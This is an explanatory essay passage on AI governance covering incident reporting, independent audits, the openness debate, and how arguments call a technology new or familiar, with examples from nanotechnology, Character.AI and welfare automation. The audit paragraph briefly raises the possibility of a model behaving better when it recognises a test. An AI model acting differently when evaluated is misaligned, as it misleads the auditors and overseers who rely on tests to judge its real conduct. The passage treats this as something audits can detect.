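Incident reporting could help with both new harms and older ones made larger. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It covers grave events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so it would not cover a faulty score that caused a family to lose its flat. A broader system could record both, along with near misses, which American aviation has collected through a confidential reporting system since 1976. Regulators would also need to know how often people use each AI system, because ten failures in a thousand uses are much worse than ten in a billion.

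Independent audits could also serve both concerns. An auditor with access to a model and its records can check whether it recommends fewer Black applicants and whether it behaves better when it recognises a test. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) argue in *Risk of What?* that safety assessments should cover psychological harms as well as physical ones. They advise against adding systemic harms, such as entrenched inequality, because current safety methods cannot handle them. This is a sensible limit for a product test, which can show how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager but not how a whole industry affects wages. Someone else would have to study those effects, with a separate budget.

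The two concerns still conflict over openness. Researchers who study bias benefit from models they can download and examine, while those who fear misuse or loss of control want the most powerful models kept private. Publishing the details of an incident helps victims find out what happened to them, but attackers may also learn from those details. Enforcing limits on who trains large models could require governments to monitor data centres and their customers, which would add to the surveillance that many critics of AI already oppose.

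### Novelty as a move in an argument

People also call a technology new or familiar because it helps their case. Scholars who studied the public argument over nanotechnology in the 2000s noticed a regular sequence. Promoters first announced a revolution, which attracted money and allies. In 2004, for example, an American under-secretary of commerce spoke of making the blind see and the deaf hear. Critics agreed that the technology was new and concluded that nobody could know its side effects. Promoters then played down the novelty, saying that engineers were only making things smaller and that soot had always contained tiny particles. Critics could respond by questioning whether people should tolerate soot either.

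The same moves appear in disputes about AI. Character.AI advertised characters that feel alive, but in court it compared its chatbots to video games and other media familiar to judges. In the surveillance dispute, the roles were reversed, with the developer, Anthropic, stressing novelty and its customer, the Pentagon, relying on existing law. Knowing whether someone calls a technology new is therefore not enough to tell whether they want to promote or restrict it.

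A self-serving claim can still be true, so it helps to ask which sense of "new" the speaker's argument depends on. Character.AI could be right that grief and suicide are old harms and that people also blamed earlier media for them, but that would not show that a conversation affects a teenager the way a song does. Likewise, a critic who calls a chatbot's influence unprecedented has not shown that negligence law cannot deal with it.

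A precedent cited in defense of an AI system can also draw attention to an old harm that people had stopped noticing. When Indiana's automated welfare system refused applicants over a missing document, its defenders could have replied that caseworkers sometimes did the same. If so, applicants needed a better way to appeal both kinds of refusal, and banning the software would have helped only some of them.
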